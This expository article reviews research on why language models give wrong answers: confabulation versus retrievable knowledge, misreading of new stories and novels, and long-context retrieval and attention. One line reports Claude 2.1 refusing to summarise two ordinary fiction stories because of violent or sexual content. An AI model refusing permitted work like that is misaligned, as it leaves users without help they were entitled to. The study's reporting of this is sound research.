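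Xia and colleagues found an especially clear case in Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from 2024. When they gave it a definition of "unilateralism" and asked for the word, it answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. When they added that the word begins with "u", it answered "unilateralism" 20 times out of 20. A wrong first letter never produced the right word. Across six models, when a model had missed an English word 21 times, giving it the correct first letter led to a success rate 50 percentage points higher than asking again without the letter. The researchers could not tell whether the models were retrieving the word or searching for one that fitted both the letter and the definition.

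When the researchers rejected "isolationism" and let Qwen2.5-72B report that the word was on the tip of its tongue, it replied that it did not know the word. In general, the models' reports did not distinguish words they could recognise from words they could not. A chatbot's statement that it does not know a fact is therefore poor evidence that the fact is missing from its weights.

### Rewording the question

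Kim and colleagues proposed a test that needs no hint and no access to the original text. It repeats a question in other words, with other instructions about the form of the answer, and with different amounts of randomness in the model's choice of words. None of these changes adds information about the answer. Let C be the set of all these conditions, including the original question. If the original answer was wrong, the question gets one of three labels:

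- **Semantic illusion**: ∃ c ∈ C such that the answer is correct.
- **Expressed uncertainty**: ∀ c ∈ C the answer is not correct, and ∃ c ∈ C such that the model voices doubt or declines to answer.
- **Confabulation**: ∀ c ∈ C the answer is incorrect and the model voices no doubt.

Under this scheme, only semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, since output that expresses doubt warns the user. The term "semantic illusion" comes from the Moses illusion, in which people fail to notice that a question about the ark names Moses instead of Noah.

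The measured share of confabulations depends on how many rewordings are tried. If another rewording produces the right answer, a confabulation is relabeled as a semantic illusion, and further rewordings can't reverse that because the correct answer still counts. The measured share is therefore an upper bound on the share of errors that no rewording would correct. About ten rewordings gave nearly the same labels as thirty.

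Kim and colleagues applied the test to two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024 and Gemma 3 12B from 2025. When the models were instructed to give only an answer, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When the instructions also invited them to answer "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%, while semantic illusions hardly changed. Most of the confabulations therefore occurred only when the models weren't invited to decline, which fits the account of guessing in the previous section. But a single expression of uncertainty under any condition is enough to change an error's label, so the 4% doesn't mean that these models would usually answer "I don't know" to an ordinary user.

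A model can confabulate about a fact it has stored. The instructions called for short answers without reasoning, so if the model could recall a fact only by reasoning, its wrong answer would have counted as a confabulation. Calderon and colleagues can separate such cases from facts that were never stored, because they prompt the model with text from the original passage. This method requires knowing which passage the model trained on.

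The "semantic illusion" label can be wrong in the opposite way, because some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. On a typical question with this label, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. One correct answer is enough for the label, and a model that picks at random among ten plausible answers has a 65% chance of getting at least one right in ten tries. Kim and colleagues checked that their rewordings did not give the answer away, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. The share of confabulations could therefore be higher or lower than the share of facts that are actually missing from the model.

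These results are compatible with WikiProfile, where scores did not differ significantly between everyday wording and wording close to Wikipedia's. Rewording can correct some answers and make others wrong without changing the average.

### Which remedies work on which errors

The labels do predict fairly well which errors are easy to correct. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, giving each only the original question. Methods that rely on the model's uncertainty corrected 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that supply outside information corrected more confabulations than the other methods did, but still only about 20% of them, and they too did better on semantic illusions. Kim and colleagues suggest that the added information often lacked the fact the model needed.

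Some of the difference could just reflect difficulty, since a question that a model gets wrong in every wording is probably hard, and most remedies do little for hard questions. Still, it makes sense for a chatbot user to try rewording the question first, because that takes almost no effort. If several versions produce the same wrong answer, only a source that contains the fact is likely to help.

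### Errors on facts the model has just got right

Rewording the prompt can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, studied this in three small models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. They asked each question six times and counted the fact as known if all six answers were right, and as unknown if all six were wrong. They then changed the surrounding prompt and asked again about the known facts.

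The models now got 4 to 24% of the known questions wrong. Error rates were highest when the prompt began with several questions and false answers, but mild changes caused errors too. Llama 3.1 8B had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt told it to be truthful and accurate.

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, left out the prompts with false answers and added requests like those users write. The same three models still got 3 to 14% of the known questions wrong. A question counted as known after six right answers, but a model that is right 95% of the time has a 74% chance of getting six in a row, so some of these errors are ordinary variation.

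The next experiment gives better evidence that errors on known facts differ from errors on unknown ones. The researchers measured how the models' internal activity differed, on average, between right and wrong answers, then added that difference while the models were answering. This technique, called steering, supplies no facts. On one of the two question sets, it corrected 13 to 21% of the errors on known facts but only 5 to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. The few corrections on "unknown" facts also suggest that six wrong answers do not prove a fact is missing, and Calderon and colleagues would probably have found some of these facts encoded.

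Marking can also create apparent errors. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examines 300 questions that a model answered correctly before further training in a specialist subject and, according to an automatic marker, wrongly afterwards. In 77.3% of the cases, the problem was the form or length of the answer rather than forgetting. Showing the model four worked examples recovered 90% of the answers. *HACK* also required an exact match, but its researchers checked 40 supposed errors by hand and found only one that was essentially correct.

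*HACK* also sorts errors by how certain the model was, measured by the probabilities it gave to its words and by how much its answers varied in meaning. Depending on the model, the questions and the measure, 9 to 43% of the errors on known facts were made with high certainty. The same questions produced these confident errors under different prompts more often than chance would explain. Such errors are a problem for any safeguard that makes a chatbot decline to answer when its certainty is low. Simhi and colleagues found that these safeguards worked well on errors in general but much less well on confident errors about known facts.

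## Do chatbots misread new stories that are in front of them?

When a model has the full text of a new story, missing facts about the plot can't explain its mistakes. The model still needs general knowledge, such as what cold does to a stranded climber, but large models have plenty of that. A mistake about the plot must then come from how the model reads the text or decides to answer.

### Writers judge summaries of their own stories

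Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reading Subtext*, asked nine writers for short stories that had never appeared online. Eight of the writers had a writing degree and seven had published before. The writers supplied 25 stories, averaging about 4,300 tokens, with none longer than 9,900. Around the start of 2024, the researchers asked GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 to summarise each story in about 400 words and add some analysis. All three models have long been superseded, so the results are historical. Claude refused to summarise two of the stories, one about a shooting and one involving sex and robbery.

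Each writer then rated the summaries of their own stories from 1 to 4. For faithfulness, a 4 meant everything was correct, and a 3 meant the summary was mostly accurate but unclear in places. Seven of them also marked individual errors.

| Model | Summaries rated 4 for faithfulness | Average faithfulness rating | Faithfulness errors marked | Unsupported interpretations marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
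| GPT-4 | 44% | 3.12 | 16 | 18 |
| Claude 2.1 | 30% | 2.65 | 26 | 16 |
| Llama 2 | 8% | 1.92 | 62 | 70 |

The percentages are less precise than they look. Summaries rated 4 contained 0.89 marked faithfulness errors on average, and summaries rated 3 contained 0.87. Some of the "perfect" summaries therefore had mistakes, and some of the others may only have been vague.

Llama 2's 8% is partly a result of the procedure used for the longer stories. These didn't fit in its context, so the researchers had it summarise them in pieces and then summarise the summaries. In doing so, it sometimes merged two characters or split one into two.

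The writers gave 56% of GPT-4's summaries the top rating for analysis, and one writer said that a summary contained analysis the writer hadn't thought of. ChatGPT's good remarks about *The Savage Detectives* may have come from published criticism. But nobody had published criticism of these stories, so GPT-4 must have worked out its interpretations from the text and its general knowledge of fiction.

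### Were the stories really new to the models?

To check, the researchers measured the stories' perplexity, which is high when a model predicts a text poorly. Suppose a text has N tokens, and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. Outsiders couldn't calculate this for GPT-4 or Claude, so the researchers used a small version of Llama 2. The first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which is in Llama 2's training data, scored 1.3, so the model could almost recite it. The 25 stories scored between 9.2 and 21.6.

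This rules out memorisation, at least for Llama 2. But a text that appeared only once in the training data might still score like a new one, so the writers' assurance that their stories had never been online is better evidence that the stories were new to the models.

Stories that looked more like the training data, as measured by perplexity, did not get better summaries. Perplexity had a correlation of 0.00 with the faithfulness ratings and 0.14 with the average of all four ratings, which was not statistically significant. But all 25 stories were new, so the comparison can't show whether GPT-4 would have done better on a story it had seen in training.

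### What the models missed

In one story, a narrator on a mountain summit says, "The cold settled into me," by which the writer meant that the narrator died. A summary said instead that the narrator decided to stay there. In another story, the narrator thinks a man called Arkady looks nice, and the narrator's cheeks feel warm. Claude did not recognise this as attraction. Subbiah and colleagues think Claude assumed a conventional heterosexual, monogamous relationship instead of following the text.

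Both passages use short, simple sentences but leave the reader to infer the important fact. If comprehension is the limit, errors should appear where the reader has to infer something, and the other errors mostly fit that pattern. Of the 42 faithfulness errors marked in GPT-4's and Claude's summaries, 13 were about feelings, 11 about what a character did and 11 about why something happened, but only four were about the setting and three about who a character was. The summaries may have contained fewer statements about settings, though, so these counts are not error rates.

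Ten of the stories had an unreliable narrator, whom the reader is not supposed to trust, like Ines in *The Salt Ledger*. One claims to want a small, normal life, then says that his new girlfriend is just like him and loves travelling. GPT-4 wrote that the two shared a desire for a simple life. It treated the narrator's description of himself as true and applied it to his girlfriend too, although the only detail he gives about her, her love of travelling, suggests otherwise.

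All three models got lower ratings on the stories with unreliable narrators, but the differences were small. Averaged over the four qualities the writers rated, GPT-4's rating fell from 3.45 to 3.28 and Claude's from 3.29 to 2.89. With only 25 stories, these averages are weak evidence of a general problem, and the example is more persuasive. Flashbacks seemed to cause no trouble, as GPT-4 and Claude got slightly higher ratings on stories with them.

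The study also had no summaries by human readers for comparison. A writer knows what their story is meant to imply, but an attentive stranger might also have missed the death on the summit. The ratings show how often the models failed to understand what the writer meant, but not how much worse they were than an ordinary reader.

### Models that mark summaries too generously

Checking summaries by hand is slow, so researchers often have a language model do it. Subbiah and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude the stories, the summaries and the same questions that the writers had answered. Claude rated 85% of the summaries as perfectly faithful, while the writers gave that rating to 27%. GPT-4's ratings were too high mainly for its own summaries. It rated 64% of them as perfect, while the writers rated 44% as perfect. GPT-4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.37 with the writers', and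 Claude's were almost uncorrelated with them (0.05).

The researchers also tried FABLES, a 2024 method in which a language model checks each claim in a summary separately. It gave all three models an average score of about 0.99 out of 1. Part of the disagreement with the writers arises because FABLES scores individual claims rather than whole summaries. A summary with one wrong claim out of 30 is not perfect, but 97% of its claims are right. This difference can't explain why FABLES gave Llama 2 the same score as GPT-4, when the writers had marked almost four times as many faithfulness errors in Llama 2's summaries.

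A model that misses a hint when it summarises a story will probably miss it again when it checks the summary. So high faithfulness scores from model judges of that period are poor evidence that the summaries were right about anything a story only implies.

### True and false claims about new novels

In *One Thousand and One Pairs*, Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024) used questions with fixed answers, which don't need a judge. For this test, called NoCha, they followed the original FABLES project in recruiting people who had already read recent books. These readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, 63 of them published in 2023 or 2024. Each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character.

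The NoCha website gives an example from the novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, can't work out what type of portal a certain key opens, and the false claim is that she can. She fails because the "key" is really a cure for poisoning.

The models judged claims in pairs, but saw only one claim at a time. For each claim, a model got the full text of the book, explained its reasoning and answered true or false. A pair counted as correct only if both answers were right, so flipping a coin for each claim would get 25% of the pairs right on average.

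GPT-4o, the best of the 2024 models, got 55.8% of the pairs right, while Claude 3 Opus got 49.4% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 48.1%. The five open models all scored below 25%. Scores can be this low because a model that calls every claim true gets no pairs right. The models did not all answer the same pairs, since some books were too long for some models, but GPT-4o also came first on the 354 pairs that all six commercial models answered.

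People did far better. New readers of six of the books agreed with the answer key on 148 of 152 single claims, or 97%. GPT-4o's comparable score for single claims was 77%. On whole pairs, the readers agreed with the key at least 72 times out of 76, or 95%. (One of the few disagreements arose because the person who wrote the claims had confused *The Great Gatsby* with its film version.)

The published counts also show what kind of mistake GPT-4o made. Across 617 pairs of one true and one false claim, it judged 478 of the true claims and 468 of the false claims correctly. It got both claims right in 344 pairs, only the true claim right in 134, only the false claim right in 124, and neither right in 15.

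| GPT-4o's answers to a pair | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 344 | 55.8% |
| Called both claims true | 134 | 21.7% |
| Called both claims false | 124 | 20.1% |
| Called the true claim false and the false claim true | 15 | 2.4% |

GPT-4o almost never swapped the two answers, calling the true claim false and the false one true, as a model with a clear but mistaken idea of the plot often would have. In 42% of the pairs it gave the same answer to two claims that contradict each other, which suggests that it had not used the detail that separates them. The table also shows that few of its correct pairs were luck, because guessing without regard to the claims would, on average, produce as many swapped pairs as correct ones.

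Some of the errors look like failures to connect two parts of a book. In *How to Solve Your Own Murder*, Emily Sparrow was pregnant in 1966, and either of two men could be the father. Much later in the book, one of them, John, tells Emily's granddaughter that he is her grandfather. Gemini 1.5 Pro rejected the claim that the child was John's because the novel never explicitly named the father. Blaming Tomas for the burned account book in *The Salt Ledger* would be the same kind of mistake.

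Other errors may come from an overly strict standard of proof. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rejected a true claim that described a ghost in Nora Roberts's *Inheritance* as benevolent. It acknowledged that the ghost seemed helpful and played music for the heroine, but objected that the novel doesn't explicitly call her benevolent. The instructions were to answer false if any part of a claim was false, which may have encouraged such objections.

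Models also differed in how readily they accepted claims. Claude 3 Opus was right about 82% of the true claims but 65% of the false ones, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was right about 60% of the true claims and 84% of the false ones. A tendency to accept or reject claims could make a model get many pairs wrong even if it understood the books fairly well.

### Which claims were hardest

For 121 of the pairs, the researchers had readers note how much of the book someone would need to judge each one. The table combines the results of the six commercial models.

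| Evidence needed | Share of the 121 pairs | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% |
| Several parts of the book | 47.9% | 41.6% |

Accuracy fell as the evidence became more spread out, which fits a limit of comprehension. But such a limit should cause few errors when a sentence or two is enough, and the models got 40% of those pairs wrong. The figure in the top row is uncertain because it comes from only 15 pairs. The models may also have failed to find the right sentence in texts that averaged 127,000 tokens. NoCha tests finding and understanding together, so a low score doesn't show which one failed. Length is a less likely explanation for the errors in *Reading Subtext*, because GPT-4 and Claude summarised the longest stories about as well as the shortest.

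Accuracy also varied with a book's setting. The six models got 56.4% of the pairs right for historical fiction, 46.8% for contemporary fiction and 38.8% for speculative fiction, which includes fantasy and science fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models can use their general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world, but have to learn the rules of an invented world from the book. If so, some of what looks like good reading is background knowledge, even with a new novel, as it is with people.

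The speculative books were longer on average, which might explain some of their low score. Length can't explain the difference between the other two groups, because the historical books were longer than the contemporary ones. The claims about some kinds of book may also have been harder.

### Right answers for wrong reasons

The models sometimes answered correctly even though they had misread the book. Three of the researchers checked the models' explanations for seven books they had read themselves. The explanation was faulty for 17% of Claude 3 Opus's correct answers, 22% of GPT-4o's and 66% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's.

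One of these explanations contained a fabrication. GPT-4o correctly rejected a false claim that Grace, in the thriller *Safe and Sound*, calls Levi to help her dispose of a body. It said that she had called his brother Tyson, and as evidence it quoted a passage in which Tyson grabs her by the neck. Part of the quotation is real, but the sentence about her neck is not in the book and the attack never happens. GPT-4o had the whole novel in its context, so supplying a text doesn't always prevent a model from inventing things about it.

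### Does it help to have seen the book before?

Even with a recent novel, a model may have trained on reviews or excerpts. A closed-book test, in which the model answers without the text, can look for such exposure. Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025), in *CLIPPER*, ran one on three small open models, using pairs of claims like NoCha's about out-of-copyright books that the models may well have seen in training. All three scored 0% when given only the title and author, and 33%, 36% and 51% when given the full text.

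Pham and colleagues conclude that having memorised a book did not affect performance, but their results don't fully support that. A score of 0% is well below the 25% expected from random guessing, so the models can't have been guessing independently on each claim. They must have given both claims the same answer, or no usable answer, in almost every pair. A model could do that whether or not it remembered something about the book.

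Karpinska and colleagues had already pointed out a more basic weakness of closed-book tests. A model may remember too little of a book to answer questions without the text, but enough to follow the book more easily with it. Measuring this effect would require comparing a model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar books of equal difficulty, with the text supplied for both.

*CLIPPER* also contains some evidence that the small models' low scores on new novels were not due to missing facts. Pham and colleagues trained them further on thousands of claims about the old books, each with a worked explanation. This raised the NoCha score of Llama 3.1 8B from 16.5% to 32.2%, and the other two models also reached about 32%. The training could hardly have taught them the plots of novels from 2023 and 2024. It may have taught them to look for evidence more carefully. But since all three had started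 below 25%, it may partly have taught them to stop giving the same answer to both claims in a pair.

### How much of the failure remains

Misreading had become less common by early 2025 but still occurred. Pham and colleagues report that the top NoCha score was then 67.4%, by OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason before it answers. o1-preview scored almost 12 points higher than GPT-4o but still got about a third of the pairs wrong.

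In *SagaScale* (2026), a different test based on full-length novels, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored as high as 72.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as high as 79.6. Both models are from 2025. The two tests differ too much for the higher scores alone to prove progress. Neither result shows how well the models of late 2026 read, though they are probably better.

The most recent evidence on hidden meaning comes from *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026). Language models wrote fictional stories that stood for 27 historical events without naming the events or the people and places involved. Six models from 2025 then interpreted the stories, with instructions to read either as a literary critic or as a historian looking for historical connections. The researchers also tried adding an author's name typical of the country where the event took place. The table shows how often each model identified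 the event.

| Model | As a critic | As a historian | As a historian, with an author's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 61.5% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44.8% | 65.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.6% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.1% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.1% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.1% | 48.9% | 53.0% |

Given the same stories, GPT-5-mini found the event in 11% of them when told to read as a critic and 63% when told to read as a historian. It could often work out the hidden meaning but did not do so, or did not mention it, unless the instructions pointed it towards history. A critic who discusses a story's themes without naming a historical event hasn't necessarily misread the story.

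The same thing might explain some of the subtext that GPT-4 and Claude left out of their summaries in 2024, since the models were asked only for a summary with some analysis. It doesn't explain the error in the summary of the summit story, which replaced a death with a decision to stay.

Asking a chatbot directly about hidden meanings is therefore worth a try. However, the historian's scores reflect knowledge as well as reading, because a model needs to know about an event to recognise it in disguise. The author's name probably also helped by narrowing down the possible countries. Stories written by language models may be easier for other models to interpret than stories by people. Ahuja and colleagues did not test human readers.

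Researchers found that models were less skilful at creating subtext. In a game modelled on the board game Dixit, one player gives a clue to a picture and scores only if some, but not all, of the other players identify it. GPT-5's clues were so obvious that every other player identified the picture about 75% of the time, compared with 59% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. To do well, a player has to judge what each of the others will understand, so these scores don't show that the models would miss a subtle clue written by someone else.

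## Does the model fail to find the passage or to understand it?

To work out that Ines lied in *The Salt Ledger*, a chatbot given the whole book must read the letters and digits correctly, find the harbour log among hundreds of pages, and conclude from the log that Tomas could not have burned the account book. A failure at any step leads to the same wrong answer, but only a failure at the last is a failure of comprehension in the ordinary sense.

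### Taking in the characters

With plain text, models rarely fail at this step, except on questions about spelling. A scanned page is harder because the model has to recognise the writing in an image. If it reads the date in the harbour log as the 11th instead of the 17th, it will place Tomas ashore that night, however well it reasons afterwards.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which came with an image. The questions form groups of four close variants. The five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, answered 96 to 98% correctly on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would get all four variants right four times in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%.

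Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 sort the wrong answers by cause, and it attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, attributed 72%. Misjudged positions and directions made up 31% of all wrong answers and miscounted objects 23%, so misread text and all other visual errors together made up at most 19%. Only 44 of the questions were about reading text in images. The exam is therefore better evidence that models judge pictures poorly than that they misread scanned pages, although reading text in images was among the hardest subjects for the models and the easiest for people.

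Extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned at high rather than low effort, its score for consistent success rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. One likely reason is that reasoning can fix a calculation error but can't recover a detail the model never picked up.

These error rates don't show how often a model misreads an ordinary document. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, and Google's Gemini generated most of the images. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a separate set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also revealed consistent weaknesses.

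### How attention finds a passage

A chatbot writes its answer one token at a time, and attention lets it draw on earlier text for each one. A model has many attention heads. Each head scores every earlier token for its relevance to the next one, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and gathers information from the tokens in proportion to their shares. If the relevant word has a score of s, its share is:

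share = e^s ÷ (e^s + the sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

If the relevant word scores 5 and 1,000 other tokens score −5 each, the relevant word gets 96% of the attention. With 30,000 such tokens, its share falls to 42%, because many tiny amounts add up. Adding three words that also score 5 to the shorter text cuts the share to 25%. In principle, then, a passage can lose attention because the text is long or because it contains similar passages.

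Some attention heads are especially important for finding information in a text. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified these "retrieval heads" with a needle-in-a-haystack test, in which researchers plant a sentence in a long, unrelated text and ask the model about it. A head counts as a retrieval head if it often focuses on the word in the planted sentence that the model is copying into its answer. Versions of a model that had been trained further used the same retrieval heads as the original.

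*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that this method counts only word-for-word copying, so it may miss heads that find a passage by its meaning. The planted sentence is also easier to find than a clue in a novel because, as Karpinska and colleagues note, it is unrelated to the text around it.

A model may locate the right passage and still fail to use it. *DySCO* (2026) tested models on a task that required finding a new piece of information at each step. The retrieval heads kept ranking the right piece highly, but attention on it fell as the text got longer, and the models did worse.

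### Did the answer come from the text or the weights?

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, tried to detect unfaithful answers from attention alone. For each head and each new token, they calculated:

lookback ratio = average attention per context token ÷ (average attention per context token + average attention per token of the answer so far)

A low ratio means that the attention head is drawing mostly on what the model has already written. Chuang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the ratios of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model, using question-answering data, and tested it on summaries. When passages were marked out in advance, the classifier ranked a faithful passage above an unfaithful one 85% of the time, where chance would be 50%. When it had to judge every stretch of eight tokens, the figure fell to 66%.

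Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measured separately how much a model uses the context and how much it uses knowledge stored in its weights. Their context score compares the model's internal representation of each new token with those of the context tokens that an attention head attends to most. Their knowledge score measures how much the feed-forward layers, where models are thought to store much of their knowledge, change the prediction of the next token. In Llama 2 7B, unfaithful answers had lower context scores than faithful ones in 1,006 of 1,024 heads, and higher knowledge scores in the later layers.

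Sun and colleagues concluded that the heads sometimes failed to attend to the right material, but that more often the model lost the information after attending to it. If so, many of these errors were not failures to find the passage. When the researchers disrupted the heads that copy information, or amplified the layers that add stored knowledge, truthful answers became less likely, and the effect was larger than when they made the same changes elsewhere in the model. This is better evidence of a cause than a correlation, though it comes from an old, small model. When used to detect unfaithful answers, the combined score ranked a faithful and an unfaithful answer in the right order about 75% of the time for both Llama 2 7B and the newer Llama 3 8B.

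A more direct method is to change the text and see whether the answer changes. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the supplied passages with a false one and asked the question again. An answer with the false value must have come from the passages, and one with the original value from memory. Across six open models with up to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7% of classifiable answers came from memory. The larger models nearly always attached a citation to these answers too.

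Abbas and colleagues used these results to test ten ways of detecting the source of an answer. The best ones compared the model's predictions for the disputed word with and without the passages, and ranked pairs of answers correctly about 79% of the time. The usual method, in which another model is used to check whether a passage supports the claim, did no better than chance. The researchers think even the best detectors measure what information a model had rather than which information it used to answer.

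The problem is worst with familiar documents, because a model can write the same sentence from memory or from the page, as *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) points out. With an unseen novel, the source of a correct detail is usually obvious. A model that names the ferry as the *Petrel*, for example, is very unlikely to have got the name from its weights.

None of these measures detects misunderstanding. A chatbot that blames Tomas on the basis of Ines's testimony in chapter 3 could get an excellent score, because it has relied heavily on the context. Changing the text works with any model, but the attention-based measures require access to a model's internal activity, which outside researchers don't have for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

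### The same question in a longer text

If a model answers a question correctly when the text is short and wrongly when it is long, the difficulty of the question can't explain the change. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the information needed for a problem at the start, the question at the end and unrelated essays in between. They separately asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With texts of 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy at solving them fell by 24.2%.

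In one of their examples, the filler was 25,000 blank spaces. The problem gave x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, and asked for x3. The model wrote that x2 equals 100, then said it could not find x3 because it did not have the value of x2. It had found the information and drawn the first conclusion, but failed to use that conclusion.

Du and colleagues went further and blocked the model's attention to the filler, leaving only a gap between the information and the question. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 percentage points on every task at 30,000 tokens. They concluded that length itself lowers accuracy. Consistent with this, Mistral 7B's accuracy on mathematics problems in the longest texts rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when it first recited the relevant information and then solved the problem from the recitation alone.

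Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in various kinds of filler and tested five small open models. With neutral filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right at least 96% of the time, even in texts of 32,000 tokens. Blocking attention to the same filler lowered its accuracy by 46 percentage points. Liu argues that blocking creates long gaps of a kind absent from the model's training, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of length. Blank spaces are also a poor control. On general-knowledge questions, about 4,000 tokens of blanks lowered the model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, while the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%.

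Liu attributes the errors to competition from similar statements. When the filler consisted of other statements about secret codes, accuracy in long texts fell to between 11 and 21%. The share of attention on the right statement predicted the errors far better than length did. However, nearly all of the drop in accuracy came from statements that gave the river a different code. Such a text contradicts itself, and even a careful person couldn't know which code Liu counted as correct. In texts without this contradiction, the models were right at least 97% of the time, although Liu could check this only up to about 2,000 tokens.

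Neither study settles how length affects reasoning, because Liu mostly tested finding a number and Du and colleagues mostly tested solving problems. The effect was already smaller in the large commercial models of 2024. With 30,000 blank spaces added, GPT-4o's score fell by 1 percentage point on the general-knowledge problems and 7 on the mathematics problems.

### Questions that share no words with the passage

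A model can often find a passage by matching its words to those in the question. NoLiMa, a test published in 2025, removes those matches. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the planted sentence is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To find the sentence, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

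Small models do badly at this. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answered 36.7% of the NoLiMa questions correctly in texts of 4,000 tokens and 17.2% in texts of 32,000. On another question-answering task, its score fell only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Changing how the model's attention handles positions in the text raised the NoLiMa scores to 56.5% and 29.1%. This change adds no knowledge, so the model probably made some of its errors because it failed to find the passage. In *UNREAL* (2026), similar passages that a search program had picked out for the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than random passages did, even though the right passage was always included.

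Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested larger models on questions of this kind. One planted sentence says that Stuart has been vegan for years. The easier question asks which character cannot eat fish-based meals, and the harder one asks who cannot eat brandade, a fish dish. The table shows how many of the 16 questions each of five models from 2025 answered correctly. The long text is about 180,000 tokens.

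| Model | Easier, 10,000 characters | Easier, 700,000 characters | Harder, 10,000 characters | Harder, 700,000 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-4.1 | 16 | 15 | 16 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16 | 16 | 11 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 | 16 | 16 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16 | 9 | 14 | 8 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the most informative case. It must have been able to link brandade to fish, because it answered all the harder questions when the text was short. It could also find the sentence in the long text when the question mentioned fish. It failed only when it had to make that link and search a long text at the same time, so neither missing knowledge nor an inability to draw the conclusion explains the failure.

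Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed many questions of both kinds in the long text, which looks more like a general failure to find the passage. Gemini 3 Flash missed five of the harder questions even in the short text, so length can't explain those errors. With only 16 questions in each cell, a difference of one or two means little.

Banerjee and colleagues also asked the models to cite the lines that supported their answers. In a text of 500,000 characters, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score on the harder questions from 11 to 16, but it lowered GPT-4o's from 14 to 10. Asking for the supporting lines is still useful, because a reader can then check whether the chatbot found the right passage.

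Combining two facts was not difficult in itself. When the researchers hid two facts among thousands of unrelated ones and asked a question that required both, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered correctly at least 98% of the time, even in texts of a million characters.

### Supplying only the relevant passage

The simplest way to rule out a failed search is to give the model only the passage it needs. If the error persists, search was not the cause. If the error disappears, the model may have failed to find the passage in the full text, or it may have found it and been confused by the rest. An experimenter who hands over chapter 3 and the harbour log together has also done much of the reader's work by noticing that the two belong together.

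A model can score much higher when it receives only the relevant evidence. *AuthTrace* (2026) tests this on collections of writing by a single author. On questions about one document, the model scored 28.0 when it worked from a long context and 81.6 when it received only the relevant evidence. On questions that drew on many documents, its score with only the relevant evidence fell to 69.8. Failure to find the evidence can't explain that drop, because the model already had it.

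Recent models handle a few extra pages better. *VELD-QA* (2026) compares answers based on only the needed pages with answers based on three pages chosen by a search program. When the three included every needed page, the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the needed pages alone. When the program missed a needed page, they scored 35 to 39 points lower. Most of the loss therefore came from the search program rather than from the models' reading.

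Two Gemini models from 2025 behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9, even when given every necessary page. In 87% of these errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it. Both models did much better when given that page alone, so the extra pages seem to have interfered with their reading.

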